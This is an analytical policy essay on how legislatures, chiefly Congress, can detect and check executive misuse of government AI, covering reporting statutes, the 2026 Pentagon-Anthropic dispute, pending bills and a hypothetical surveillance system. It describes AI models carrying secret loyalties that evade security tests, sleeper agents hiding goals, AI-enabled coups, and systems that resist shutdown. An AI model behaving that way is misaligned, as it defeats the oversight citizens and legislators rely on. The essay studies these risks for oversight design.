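# How Legislators Can Monitor and Object to Executive Misuse of Advanced AI

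## Why an executive that runs powerful AI is harder for a legislature to check

In legislative oversight, an elected legislature monitors how the executive branch uses its powers and money. In the United States, Congress oversees the president, the departments and the intelligence agencies. In parliamentary systems such as Germany's and the United Kingdom's, members of parliament oversee a government that usually needs the support of a majority of them. Governments have begun using advanced AI in defence, intelligence and law enforcement, and legislators need a way to find out when officials misuse it. Executive misconduct here means a use of government AI that breaks the law, or that serves to entrench officeholders or harm their opponents.

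Congress has strong formal powers over the executive. It writes the laws that agencies work under and approves their funding, to which it can attach conditions. Its committees question officials and can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees. The House can impeach officials, including the president, and the Senate can then remove them from office.

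Legislative oversight depends on information. A committee cannot subpoena a file it does not suspect exists, and a member who wants to defund a programme has to know about it. The executive holds most of that information because it runs the programmes, keeps the records and decides what to classify. Rozenshtein (2025) points out in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that Congress relies for its knowledge of intelligence matters on the branch it is trying to oversee.

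To check the executive, legislators must know what it did, understand it well enough to tell whether it was wrong, and object through a vote, a hold on money or some other act with consequences. The executive must then obey. If any of these steps fails, the misconduct goes uncorrected. For example, a senator may learn from a briefing that an agency uses AI to pick people for surveillance but be unable to tell whether it picks them fairly. Even if she can tell, she may find that no law gives her a vote on it, or the agency may carry on after she wins the vote.

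### What AI does to each step

Legislators often learn of abuses from people on the inside. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars in Lawfare, lists the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures among the scandals that came out because an employee or officer spoke up. It argues that AI systems will not do this by default, because developers will build them to keep government secrets, and that officials who notice the difference may give their most controversial work to machines. Responsibility is also harder to trace online. If a government system broke into the accounts of a rival politician, investigators might struggle to connect the break-in to an agency, let alone to the official who ordered it. People still have to buy these systems, configure them and read their output, and as long as they do,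 there will be some witnesses, but there will be fewer of them and an administration can choose them more carefully.

Legislators trying to understand how the executive uses AI face what Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the "double black box". The inner box is the AI model, whose route from input to output even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is national security secrecy, which hides the system, its data and its results from most of the people who might question them. A legislator with the right clearance can see the system and its results but still cannot fully learn how the model produced them.

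In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) writes that legislators may be unable to find out, for example, why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, what part an autonomous system played in collateral damage, or whether intelligence officials used AI to produce a key report. Congress may then not know which incidents to investigate. Patel herself adds that the reporting duties Congress uses for covert action and troop deployments assume discrete events. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of the decisions it contributes to warrant a report. She also doubts that members and their staff could evaluate the information they received.

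Objecting takes time, and Congress, with two chambers and 535 voting members, is slow by design. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the control systems of the eastern electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military AI detects the probe within milliseconds, rates it as reconnaissance for an attack, and strikes back under authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes it has knocked out foreign air defences and communications. An officer hears of the operation at 3:51, the president hears at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN later that day. Legislators could still have objected to the delegation if they had known about it, because officials wrote it at human speed well before that night. This weakens Rozenshtein's conclusion that oversight becomes impossible. Speed is a bigger obstacle when legislators can see no such earlier decision. It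 also hampers judges. The scholars in Lawfare expect that people wronged by an agency will have to seek a remedy afterwards, because no court can halt an action that has already finished.

The loss of human staff matters most when a legislature needs its laws obeyed. A legislature has no employees inside the agencies, so it relies on officials and soldiers to comply with its prohibitions, sometimes against their superiors' wishes. According to the Lawfare group, they comply because the law protects employees from dismissal for refusing to break it, because a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they do break it, and because they have their own moral and political commitments. An AI system has no job to lose and cannot be imprisoned. Some scholars therefore propose law-following AI, which would refuse illegal instructions. Without such a requirement, the group expect agencies to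 end up with systems optimised for obedience to the president.

Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, adds that no president has ever been able to supervise a workforce of nearly three million. Officials stall, misread guidance, or do not know what the president wants. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could screen every memo against his predicted preferences. Rozenshtein sees a first sign of this in the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, which he says used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email. He maintains that today's tools can do everything he describes, though the software in his example reads what staff write and is still some way from replacing them.

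### From coups to selective prosecution

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) observes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Because each of these people can refuse to cooperate, they all hold some power, whether or not the ruler wants them to. A head of state who could replace them with AI systems loyal to him alone would no longer depend on them.

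The report describes two further dangers. Someone who controls the training process could build a secret loyalty into a model that security tests miss, and each generation of models could pass it on when designing the next. Researchers have already made experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. The second danger is that a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, propaganda, weapons design and hacking.

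Davidson and his co-authors expect heavy pressure to make government AI systems follow the law, and they do not think AI will be blindly loyal by default. In their military scenario, officials facing tension with a rival power buy robots to replace soldiers and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody thinks to specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. A legislator who had seen the specification could have noticed the gap.

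The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, far beyond anything that existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025. The dangers from loyal systems also depend on governments and armies deploying them in important roles. The report therefore gives no reason to think a coup is near, but it supports settling the rules before the systems arrive, because a parliament that discovers the problem afterwards may have nobody left to carry out its vote. Forethought recommends, among other rules, that armies buy AI from several providers, that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that legislatures build their own technical expertise. It concedes that a powerful leader might remove many such protections on the way to seizing power.

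Selective prosecution, an ordinary form of executive misuse, means charging chosen people with offences that the authorities overlook in others. American law contains thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, and no government has ever had the staff to enforce them all. Officials therefore have to choose which violations to pursue, and the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. Rozenshtein worries that AI will end the need to choose, because a system could identify every visa overstay in the country and start a case against each person. Enforcement would then be harsher than Congress intended, since Congress set penalties expecting officials to overlook minor breaches.

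A vindictive administration could use AI to enforce the law selectively, searching its opponents' taxes, travel and business dealings for any breach while leaving its friends alone. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, cheap data processing could allow the prosecution of political enemies on an unprecedented scale.

Selective prosecution with AI would be hard for a legislative committee to detect. Each charge might be sound, each defendant might be guilty, and there might be no unlawful order in any file. The misconduct would lie in the choice of whom to search, and often only the record of searches would reveal it. The Lawfare article leaves open whether the legal doctrines on selective and vindictive prosecution need rethinking. It also lists prosecutions of political opponents on dubious theories among the current strains on the rule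 of law, but does not claim that AI played any part in them. Even so, selective prosecution deserves more of a legislature's attention now than a coup does, because it requires little more than data governments already hold and software similar to what they already use.

### Records, and the value of a capable government

AI could also make an executive easier to watch. Two officials who agree in person to do something improper leave no record of it. AI systems, according to the policy essay from Forethought, write out much of their reasoning and create records as they work, and other AI systems can scan those records for suspicious behaviour. A query log would expose a search that targeted only opponents. But this advantage over a human bureaucracy exists only if someone keeps the logs, nobody can alter them undetected, and legislators or people they trust can read them. If the executive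 keeps the only copy to itself, the legislature cannot use the logs to check it.

A government that does what voters elected it to do is also valuable. The Lawfare group say that an executive with powerful AI is not inherently a problem, and some of them want AI to have an expansive role. Rozenshtein warns of the dangers but also expects faster service, better compliance and less bias. An official who stalls an unlawful order may also stall a lawful one, including one that carries out a law Congress passed. Forethought's essay accepts that safeguards may slow adoption, which is a serious disadvantage for a democracy with foreign rivals.

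These considerations are a much stronger objection to barring AI from a government function until Congress approves a specific system than to letting legislators see how the executive uses the AI it has. Cullen O'Keefe's idea of Protected Use Cases would impose such a bar.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the events of 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". A vendor that accepts the clause gives up any contractual say over lawful uses, and the government's own lawyers are the first to judge which uses are lawful.

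Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would not accept the "any lawful use" standard. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company had won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about surveillance, "any lawful use" is a looser limit than it sounds, and it is up to Congress to tighten it.

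At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that shuts a supplier out of sensitive defence systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to serve the Pentagon without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

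The formal determination came on March 3, four days after the announcement. One of the statutes Hegseth used, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, requires the Secretary to notify congressional committees and explain the basis for his decision. The letters he sent did not describe what less intrusive measures the department had considered, although the statute required him to determine that none were reasonably available. So the committees received notice after the public decision, without the information that would have helped them contest it.

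Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Whose interference counts as a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25, 2026: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
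| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Exclusion stands; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She also found that the designation broke the statute. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and noted that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

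The D.C. Circuit showed the executive far more deference. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it declined to manage how the department obtains vital AI during an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both statutes. The two rulings can stand together because the definitions differ (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On November 18, the administration urged the full court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To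 Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

According to the California order, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, cannot shut down or alter a model after delivery, and has no technical way to enforce its own usage limits. The national security version of Claude includes a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. A committee that asked Anthropic how the Pentagon uses Claude would get little direct evidence, because the government and its contractors hold whatever records exist.

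The opacity of AI also helped the executive in court. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May. She and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that unpredictability could justify treating it as a risk. The majority later counted against Claude its refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. If that reasoning survives, an administration may be able to lawfully exclude an AI system because it might decline an order. That precedent would be a problem for anyone who hopes to build government AI that refuses illegal orders.

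People disagree about who should set the limits. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no developer can promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the armed forces cannot be sure of a tool they depend on if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This objection carries weight against limits set by a private company, but much less against limits set by Congress, which has the authority to decide what counts as lawful and had no vote on the January policy.

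On June 5, Trump signed a national security presidential memorandum on AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The existing text, last updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Patel complains that it never defines what is appropriate or who decides. Because the directive is departmental policy and not statute, the president could order a new one without asking Congress. Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the human-judgment requirement into law and require the Pentagon's autonomous systems to record how they select targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would reach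 final passage.

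## What the executive must report, and when

Congressional committees received letters from Hegseth about Anthropic because 10 U.S.C. § 3252 required him to write to them. Without that requirement, they might have had only his public announcement. Laws like this create reporting duties, which require officials to tell legislators about a decision or event without being asked. Congress has written many such laws for military and intelligence work, and most proposals for overseeing government AI draw on them.

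### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has a trigger, an event that obliges the executive to inform legislators. Under § 3252, the trigger is a decision to exclude a supplier. The section does not require the Secretary to explain how the Pentagon uses the suppliers it keeps, so a committee could receive a letter about Claude's removal without ever being told what work Claude had done.

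The law also determines who submits the report and who receives it. If the president must sign it, he cannot later blame a subordinate, and his lawyers will want to read it first. Having a department head sign takes less of the president's time but lets him blame that person. The recipient matters because the judiciary committees may never hear what the intelligence committees know.

Some deadlines require the executive to report before it acts, and others let it report afterward. Advance notice lets legislators argue with the president or threaten his funding while he can still change his mind. If they hear two days after the act, they can only react, and by then an AI system may have made thousands of decisions.

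A good statute lists what the report must contain, because a list makes omissions visible. Anyone comparing Hegseth's letters with § 3252, for example, could see what he had left out. A good statute also requires updates, because an AI system's model, data or purpose may change within weeks of a report.

Few reporting statutes penalize officials for failing to report. The law on covert action comes closest, because under 50 U.S.C. § 3094 no agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has signed a finding, the written decision that the law requires. It is a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001 to knowingly lie in a report that the law requires for Congress, though the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. Failing to send the report is usually not a crime. Congress can discourage delay with smaller penalties. For example, this year's drafts of the National Defense Authorization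 Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, include a provision that would limit the Pentagon's travel money until the Secretary reports on how the department acquires software (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

### The duties that already exist

The main American models differ most in what sets them off and how soon the report is due.

| Duty | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline |
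|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action, 50 U.S.C. § 3093 | The president approves a covert action | President to the intelligence committees | Before the action starts, with exceptions |
| Intelligence activities, 50 U.S.C. § 3091 | None; the duty is continuous | President to the intelligence committees | "Fully and currently"; illegal activity "promptly" |
| War Powers Resolution, 50 U.S.C. § 1543 | Forces enter hostilities, or enter a foreign country equipped for combat | President to the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore | 48 hours, then at least every six months |
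| Sensitive military cyber operations, 10 U.S.C. § 395 | The military carries out a risky operation against certain foreign targets | Secretary of Defense to the defence committees | 48 hours after the operation |
| Changes to Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon modifies the directive | Secretary of Defense to the defence committees | 30 days after the change |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | The calendar | Secretary of Defense to the defence committees | December 31 each year, through 2029 |

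A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Before authorising one, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. He sets this out in a written finding that names the agencies taking part. In an emergency he may authorise the action before the finding is written, but officials must record the decision at the time and produce the written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute.

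The president then reports the finding to the intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the Gang of Eight (the party leaders of both chambers and the heads of the two intelligence committees). If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited. The strictest reporting duty in American law therefore lets a president report late, with no fixed deadline. He must also report significant failures or changes in an action he has already approved.

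Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, notes that Congress took years and several versions to arrive at this law. It acted after scandals, including those in the intelligence agencies that the Senate's Church Committee uncovered in the 1970s, and later the Iran-Contra affair. She values the finding mainly for its effect inside the executive. It makes the president directly accountable for the decision, and several administrations have set up groups of lawyers from different agencies to check draft findings for legality. A few outsiders can then question whether the government needs to act secretly and what would happen if its role became public.

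Section 3091 instead requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones he anticipates. He must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity, along with any corrective action taken or planned. The section does not require the committees' approval before an activity starts. Because the duty to inform does not depend on a discrete event, it avoids the difficulty Patel raised about AI systems that run continuously. But the executive decides which activities are significant and whether one is illegal, and because the law sets no date, a committee will struggle to prove that a report is overdue.

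Within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, the president must submit a War Powers report explaining in writing the circumstances, his legal authority, and the expected scope and duration of the involvement. The same law limits how long the forces may stay without approval from Congress. Both requirements depend on the president sending armed forces somewhere. If an AI system damages a foreign power grid from a server in Maryland, his lawyers could argue that he has not sent forces into hostilities.

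Congress partly closed that gap by requiring notice of sensitive military cyber operations. The duty covers offensive operations, and defensive ones outside the Pentagon's own networks, when they target a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also carry at least a medium risk on one of several measures, such as collateral effects or political retaliation. Officials estimate the risk themselves, and a low estimate removes the duty to report. In Rozenshtein's scenario of the 3:47 a.m. counterattack, the Secretary would have about two days to notify the defence committees, which would hear from CNN first.

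Reporting duties for autonomous weapons centre on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 revision clarified which weapons need an extra review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, according to an official account carried by DoD ManTech. Congress has added three requirements. The NDAA for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and the reasons for them. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers, which let a weapon skip the normal review.

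In June, Trump ordered the Secretary to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which fell on September 3. If the Secretary issued a new text that day, the first of these duties did not require him to notify the committees until October 3. Weapons developers could have worked under the new rules for a month before any legislator had to be told.

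NSPM-11 also requires reports, but they go to the White House and not to Congress. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, and must report each one within 30 days to the president's national security adviser and science adviser. The president can order reports at any time, but legislators have to pass a law to require them, and he may veto it.

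Some reporting duties apply to reorganisations. Hegseth is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the president could create it under existing law and would have 60 days to notify Congress. In practice, legislators would know earlier, because the Senate must confirm the four-star commander. But they would learn little from the notice about what the command's weapons do.

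### Proposals for AI

Deeks would adapt the covert action law to high-risk AI in military and intelligence agencies. Before an agency could use such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination". This would briefly describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that the tool is necessary to promote national security, that using it would not break the law, and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The president would then have to notify certain committees within a short period that Congress would set, and keep them fully and currently informed about the tool, including significant failures and significant changes in its use.

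Her triggers are tools that could start an armed conflict or use nuclear weapons on their own, tools that use force on their own, tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and tools whose discovery could cause dangerous international tension. She summarizes these as tools that pose a significant risk to life, or that would foreseeably damage diplomatic or military relations if exposed. That summary leaves out a system that sends innocent people to court, because it neither endangers life nor damages diplomatic or military relations. A legislator drafting the bill would therefore need to keep the full list.

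Deeks expects the complaint that presidential approval would take too long, so she offers a version in which cabinet members sign for their own agencies. That would suit a government using hundreds of AI tools, but the president would no longer be personally responsible. She also suggests banning high-risk AI uses that are intended or highly likely to influence American politics, public opinion or media. The covert action law already bans covert actions with that intention. Her ban would also cover a deepfake made for foreign viewers that was very likely to mislead Americans as well.

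In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that if Congress cannot agree on a full framework, it should at least require the executive to report on its use of national security AI. Such a law would be easier to pass because it restricts nothing, but it would omit her plan's requirement that a senior official decide, in writing, that a tool is lawful and worth the risk.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis. It would also bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Secretary of Defense could personally waive this last ban for a particular system, for up to a year at a time. To do so, the Secretary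 would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the system is no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained human operators are to make errors in the same job.

The Secretary would have to notify Congress within five days of issuing a waiver to develop a system or a separate waiver to field it. The same deadline would apply to a modification that makes the system substantially different from the one the waiver covered. A change in its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets could count. The notice would have to give the rationale, test results, safeguards, the place and period of intended use, and the methods for monitoring the system after deployment. It would have to be unclassified, though the Secretary could add a classified annex. This is the most exact list of required contents in any of the AI proposals.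 A staff member could check the test results against the certification without understanding how the model works internally.

The bill also refers to Directive 3000.09 as it stood on January 25, 2023, which would keep the old text binding on autonomous weapons even after the rewrite that Trump ordered. But the bill sets no penalty if the Secretary fails to notify Congress. It requires notice only of waivers, and only the weapons ban can be waived, so the bill would not require anyone to tell Congress if the Pentagon broke the ban on domestic surveillance.

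Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June that covers more uses. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, senior Pentagon officials would have to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI and notify Congress. These uses include nuclear command, lethal targeting and cyber operations. Fully autonomous weapons would need Congress's approval. The bill would exempt semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal systems and defensive systems.

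The critics Responsible Statecraft interviewed disagree about how much these notices would achieve. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considers the exceptions in both bills strict because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation, though he concedes that a determined Pentagon can get around Congress. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, extends Patel's complaint about the undefined word "appropriate" to Slotkin's bill and asks what penalty anyone would face for violations. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather have Congress vote on each system than receive a report about a waiver. González's point about definitions is the most damaging to the reporting duty, because a Secretary who believes that his weapon already has an appropriate level of human judgment needs no waiver and so sends no notice.

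### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA covers much of this subject and, according to Liang, largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would require human judgment and records of target selection, write the Pentagon's internal review of autonomous weapons into law, and create an incident repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang finds it less specific about domestic surveillance than the bills from other Democratic senators.

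The House version has its own incident scheme, covering AI across the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk, it would identify, track, analyse and fix problems arising anywhere from development to operation. Both schemes, as Liang and MeriTalk describe them, are systems for the department to learn from its mistakes. It is useful that a committee would at least know the records exist and could ask for them, but a reporting duty would mean legislators didn't have to ask first.

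Representative Valerie Foushee offered a broader plan in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Secretary would review the risks of advanced AI in the Pentagon, including domestic surveillance and systems that resist shutdown, and report to Congress within 180 days. He would publish an unclassified summary 30 days later. Each year after the first report, he would certify that the amendment's bans on certain uses still fit the risks. This review would give legislators an overview of the whole field, but it would not alert them when an official put a particular system to a new use.

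The same legislation also has a section that would eliminate roughly 40 existing reporting requirements, according to Field's comparison of the two drafts. Congress has reasons to do this, since old requirements can take up staff time in both branches long after anyone reads the reports. But a requirement Congress wins in one defence bill can then disappear in a later one with little debate.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9, but an attempt to open debate failed on July 14, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Democrats objected to the level of spending and the war with Iran, not to the AI provisions. Staff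 of the two armed services committees began working on a compromise in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), which expected no vote before December. Adam Smith, the senior House Democrat on defence, doubted whether Trump would sign the result. After December 3, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still treated the bill's contents as unsettled.

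If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. Congress would then have to start again on the AI text. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who helped write the text, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Trump could still veto a bill that contained it.

### How triggers fail

Definitions are the most common weak point in reporting requirements. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* concerns weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this kind of definition wrongly focuses on the weapon instead of the software, which now combines the sensor data, picks the targets and decides when to strike, while the drone or missile only delivers the force. If an officer approves each strike from a list that software has produced, the weapon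 counts as human-controlled and may never appear in the yearly report, even if the officer approves everything on the list. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities.

Exemptions can move an activity from a strong reporting duty to a weak one. The covert action law does not apply to "traditional" military activities, and 10 U.S.C. § 394 classifies clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional. If the CIA plans to sabotage a foreign computer network with AI and hide the American role, the president must sign a finding and normally report it before the action begins. If the military carries out the same operation, the Secretary of Defense reports it to different committees, within 48 hours afterwards, and only if officials rate the risk high enough. So an administration that can choose which agency carries out an operation can also choose how early Congress hears of it.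 The exemption has a sensible purpose, since no president could write a finding for every military deception in a war, but it was written for familiar kinds of activity, and AI operations do not yet have an established form.

Model updates cause a different problem, because a supplier may replace a model with one that behaves differently while the contract, name and official purpose stay the same. The modification rule in Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would cover some updates, but only for weapons that already have a waiver. Foushee's amendment shows how easily a drafter can leave updates out. Its definition of a "material capability enhancement" excludes routine fine-tuning (further training on additional data) that does not materially change the system's range of abilities, and it lets the Secretary add further exclusions. That definition makes sense in the amendment, which bans AI that improves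 itself without permission. It would be a mistake in a reporting trigger, because a little fine-tuning can change whom a system flags as suspicious without giving it any new ability.

A duty to update reports when an AI system changes would also depend on someone watching for changes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon's own guidelines encourage monitoring.

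The Pentagon already requires some of the necessary record-keeping. Since September 8, its software teams that use AI to write or test code have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026). These records stay inside the department and cover software development, not surveillance or targeting. But they suggest that the Pentagon could meet a duty to report version changes without many new procedures.

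Reporting requirements triggered by a purchase are less effective for general-purpose AI systems. Congress can ask for a report whenever the Pentagon acquires a new missile, because a missile has one purpose. But if an agency buys a language model to summarise documents, an employee can use it to rank people by suspicion the next morning by typing new instructions. NSPM-11 will make this more common, because it directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff and to share AI across missions where possible. That is a reasonable way to spend public money, but it means that many new uses will not involve a purchase, a new programme or a budget line that a committee might notice.

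### A worked example

Suppose a Justice Department task force builds a system called Lantern. It connects tax, travel, immigration and benefit records from several agencies to a general-purpose model that the department already pays for. Lantern ranks people by how likely they are to have broken a federal law, and agents open investigations from the top of the list. They start using it on day 1. On day 30 the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, which ranks people differently. On day 60 an official tells Lantern to search only the records of people who have donated to the opposition party, and everyone it finds has broken some law.

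The existing reporting duty most likely to apply to Lantern comes from privacy law. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency that plans to create or significantly change a "system of records" must give the oversight committees of both chambers adequate advance notice. It must also publish new uses of the records at least 30 days ahead. If the department complied, Congress and the public would know about the merged database a month before day 1. But the Act defines such a system as records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier, and the department's lawyers could use that definition to justify sending no notice. They could say that Lantern creates no new records because the model queries each agency's database where it sits, under sharing arrangements those agencies published years ago. Even an honest notice would describe a database but not how the model ranks people,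 so it might not cover the change on day 60.

The duties designed for war and espionage would do worse, as would most of the AI proposals.

| Duty | Would it catch Lantern? | When legislators would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act notice | Yes, if lawyers accept that Lantern is a new or changed system of records | About 30 days before day 1 |
| Intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" | Only if the work counts as an intelligence activity | No fixed day |
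| Covert action finding | No, because Lantern operates at home and enforces the law | Never |
| War Powers, cyber and autonomous weapons reports | No | Never |
| Deeks's AI Determination | Probably, if Congress uses her full list and includes the Justice Department | Shortly after the president signs, possibly by day 2 |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | No, because it covers only the Pentagon | Never |
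| Gillibrand's bill | No, because it covers only the military | Never |
| Senate and House defence bills | No, because their records and incident schemes cover only the Pentagon | Never |

The FBI does both criminal and intelligence work, and the duty to inform the intelligence committees depends on which staff run Lantern. If intelligence staff ran it, the president would have to keep the committees informed and promptly report the day 60 search once the executive concluded that it was illegal. The officials who ordered the search would be the least likely to reach that conclusion. If criminal investigators ran Lantern, the duty would not apply.

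Of the new proposals, Deeks's comes closest because her list includes tools that lead directly to decisions to prosecute. The president would have to sign before day 1. If he signed on the eve of the launch and Congress borrowed the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour deadline, the committees would hear by day 2. The supplier's new model on day 30 would require an update only if someone treated it as a significant change in use, which is doubtful. The instruction on day 60 plainly is such a change. Lawyers could still argue that the proposal doesn't cover Lantern because Lantern leads to investigations, and human prosecutors decide on charges later. They could also argue that it is a law enforcement tool and not a national security one, since Deeks wrote with military and intelligence agencies in mind.

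Lantern might go unreported even if it were moved to the Pentagon. *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary of Senator Slotkin's bill by her office, describes the bill's second prohibition as a ban on using the Pentagon's AI for domestic mass surveillance. Lantern would break that ban on its first day, because nobody would have an individual legal basis for searching each person, but the bill would not require a report. The incident databases in the defence bills might not record anything either, since Lantern would be doing what its operators wanted.

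To cover Lantern, a reporting trigger would have to be based on what officials do with AI. It could, for example, apply to any federal agency that uses AI on records from more than one source to choose people for investigation, regardless of who made the software or whether the agency bought anything new. The agency would have to report before first use and state its criteria for choosing people. It would have to report again within a few days of any change to those criteria or to the model. The official who gave the day 60 instruction would then have to disclose it, break the law by not reporting it, or commit a crime by lying in the report.

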